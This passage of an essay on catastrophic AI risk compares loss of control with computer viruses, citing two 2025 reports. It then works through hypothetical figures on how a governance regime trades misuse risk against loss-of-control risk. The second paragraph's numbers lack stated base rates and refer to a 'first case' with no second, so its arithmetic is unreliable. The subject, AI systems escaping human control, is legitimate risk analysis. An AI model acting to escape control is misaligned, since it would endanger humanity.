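Loss of control wouldn't always be fatal. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares it with computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. But it could cause human extinction, which is why *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) concentrates on it.

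Suppose that one in 100 misuse catastrophes would permanently ruin humanity's future, and that one in four catastrophic losses of control would. In the first case, the yearly existential risk is about 0.01% from misuse and 0.15% from loss of control. The regime still halves the chance of a catastrophe, but it lowers the existential risk by only about 5%, and sharpening the race by little more than 5% would cancel that reduction. Someone who mainly wants to prevent millions of deaths and someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction could accept all these numbers and still disagree about whether the regime is worth the risk.
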